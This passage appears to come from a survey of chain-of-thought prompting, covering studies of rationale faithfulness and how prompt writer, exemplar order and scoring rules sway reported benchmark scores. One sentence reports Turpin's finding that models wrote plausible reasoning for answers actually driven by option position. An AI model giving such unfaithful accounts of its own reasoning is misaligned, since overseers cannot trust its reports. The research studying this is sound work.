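More faithful reasoning in the prompt might make the model's own reasoning more faithful. Ley and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B. They had the models write rationales, scored their faithfulness with a version of the early-answering test, and used the highest-scoring ones as exemplars. Measured faithfulness usually rose, but accuracy often fell. Choosing only from rationales with correct answers gave a better balance, but no selection method reliably improved faithfulness without reducing accuracy.

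Those exemplars were machine-written, and there seems to be no similar test of human-written ones. Other findings still suggest that a well-written prompt may make the output look more trustworthy without making it more faithful. Models copy the order, relevance and style of the rationales in a prompt, so an annotator who writes clearly will probably get clear reasoning back. However, the models in Turpin's study wrote plausible reasoning for answers that came from the position of an option.

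Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025, and 21.7% depended on the reasoning being faithful, meaning a true account of what the model computed. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 (40%) did. They recommend that anyone who claims a model's reasoning is faithful also report tests of faithfulness. The choice of test matters, since *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that different kinds of faithfulness measure are related but not interchangeable.

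### Reporting scores from handwritten prompts

Even if only accuracy matters, a score from a single handwritten prompt can mislead. On coin flips, LaMDA scored almost 17 points higher with annotator A's prompt than on average across the three writers' prompts. A paper that reported only A's score would be accurate, but readers would get the wrong idea of how well LaMDA could do with another person's prompt.

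The order of the exemplars matters too. LaMDA's scores generally varied little between orders, so Wei and colleagues saved computation by using a single order for the other models. But LaMDA's results are weak evidence that order will have little effect on other models or tasks. Wei and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which reordering the exemplars moved GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2, a sentiment task, from 54.3% to 93.4%.

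Ye and Durrett (2022) took a better approach. They drew three or five random sets of exemplars for each model and reported the mean and standard deviation. On e-SNLI, text-davinci-002 averaged 69.1% without explanations and 75.6% with them, but the standard deviation with explanations was 7.6 points. Someone who tried only one set could easily have found a large gain or none. Three sets are enough to show that the spread is large, though too few to measure it precisely.

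Publishing the full prompt lets others repeat the test and find mistakes, as Schaeffer's group did with the BIG-Bench Hard exemplars. But the prompt alone doesn't determine the score. Cai and colleagues used Wei's prompts on text-davinci-002 and reported 56.5% on GSM8K, while Wei and colleagues had reported 46.9%. Their SVAMP scores are within a point of each other. The scoring rule is one possible cause of the GSM8K gap, given how much the fault in GSM8K scoring programs distorted other results. A score is much easier to interpret if it is reported with the exemplars, their order, the scoring rule, and the mean and range over several prompts, preferably by different writers.
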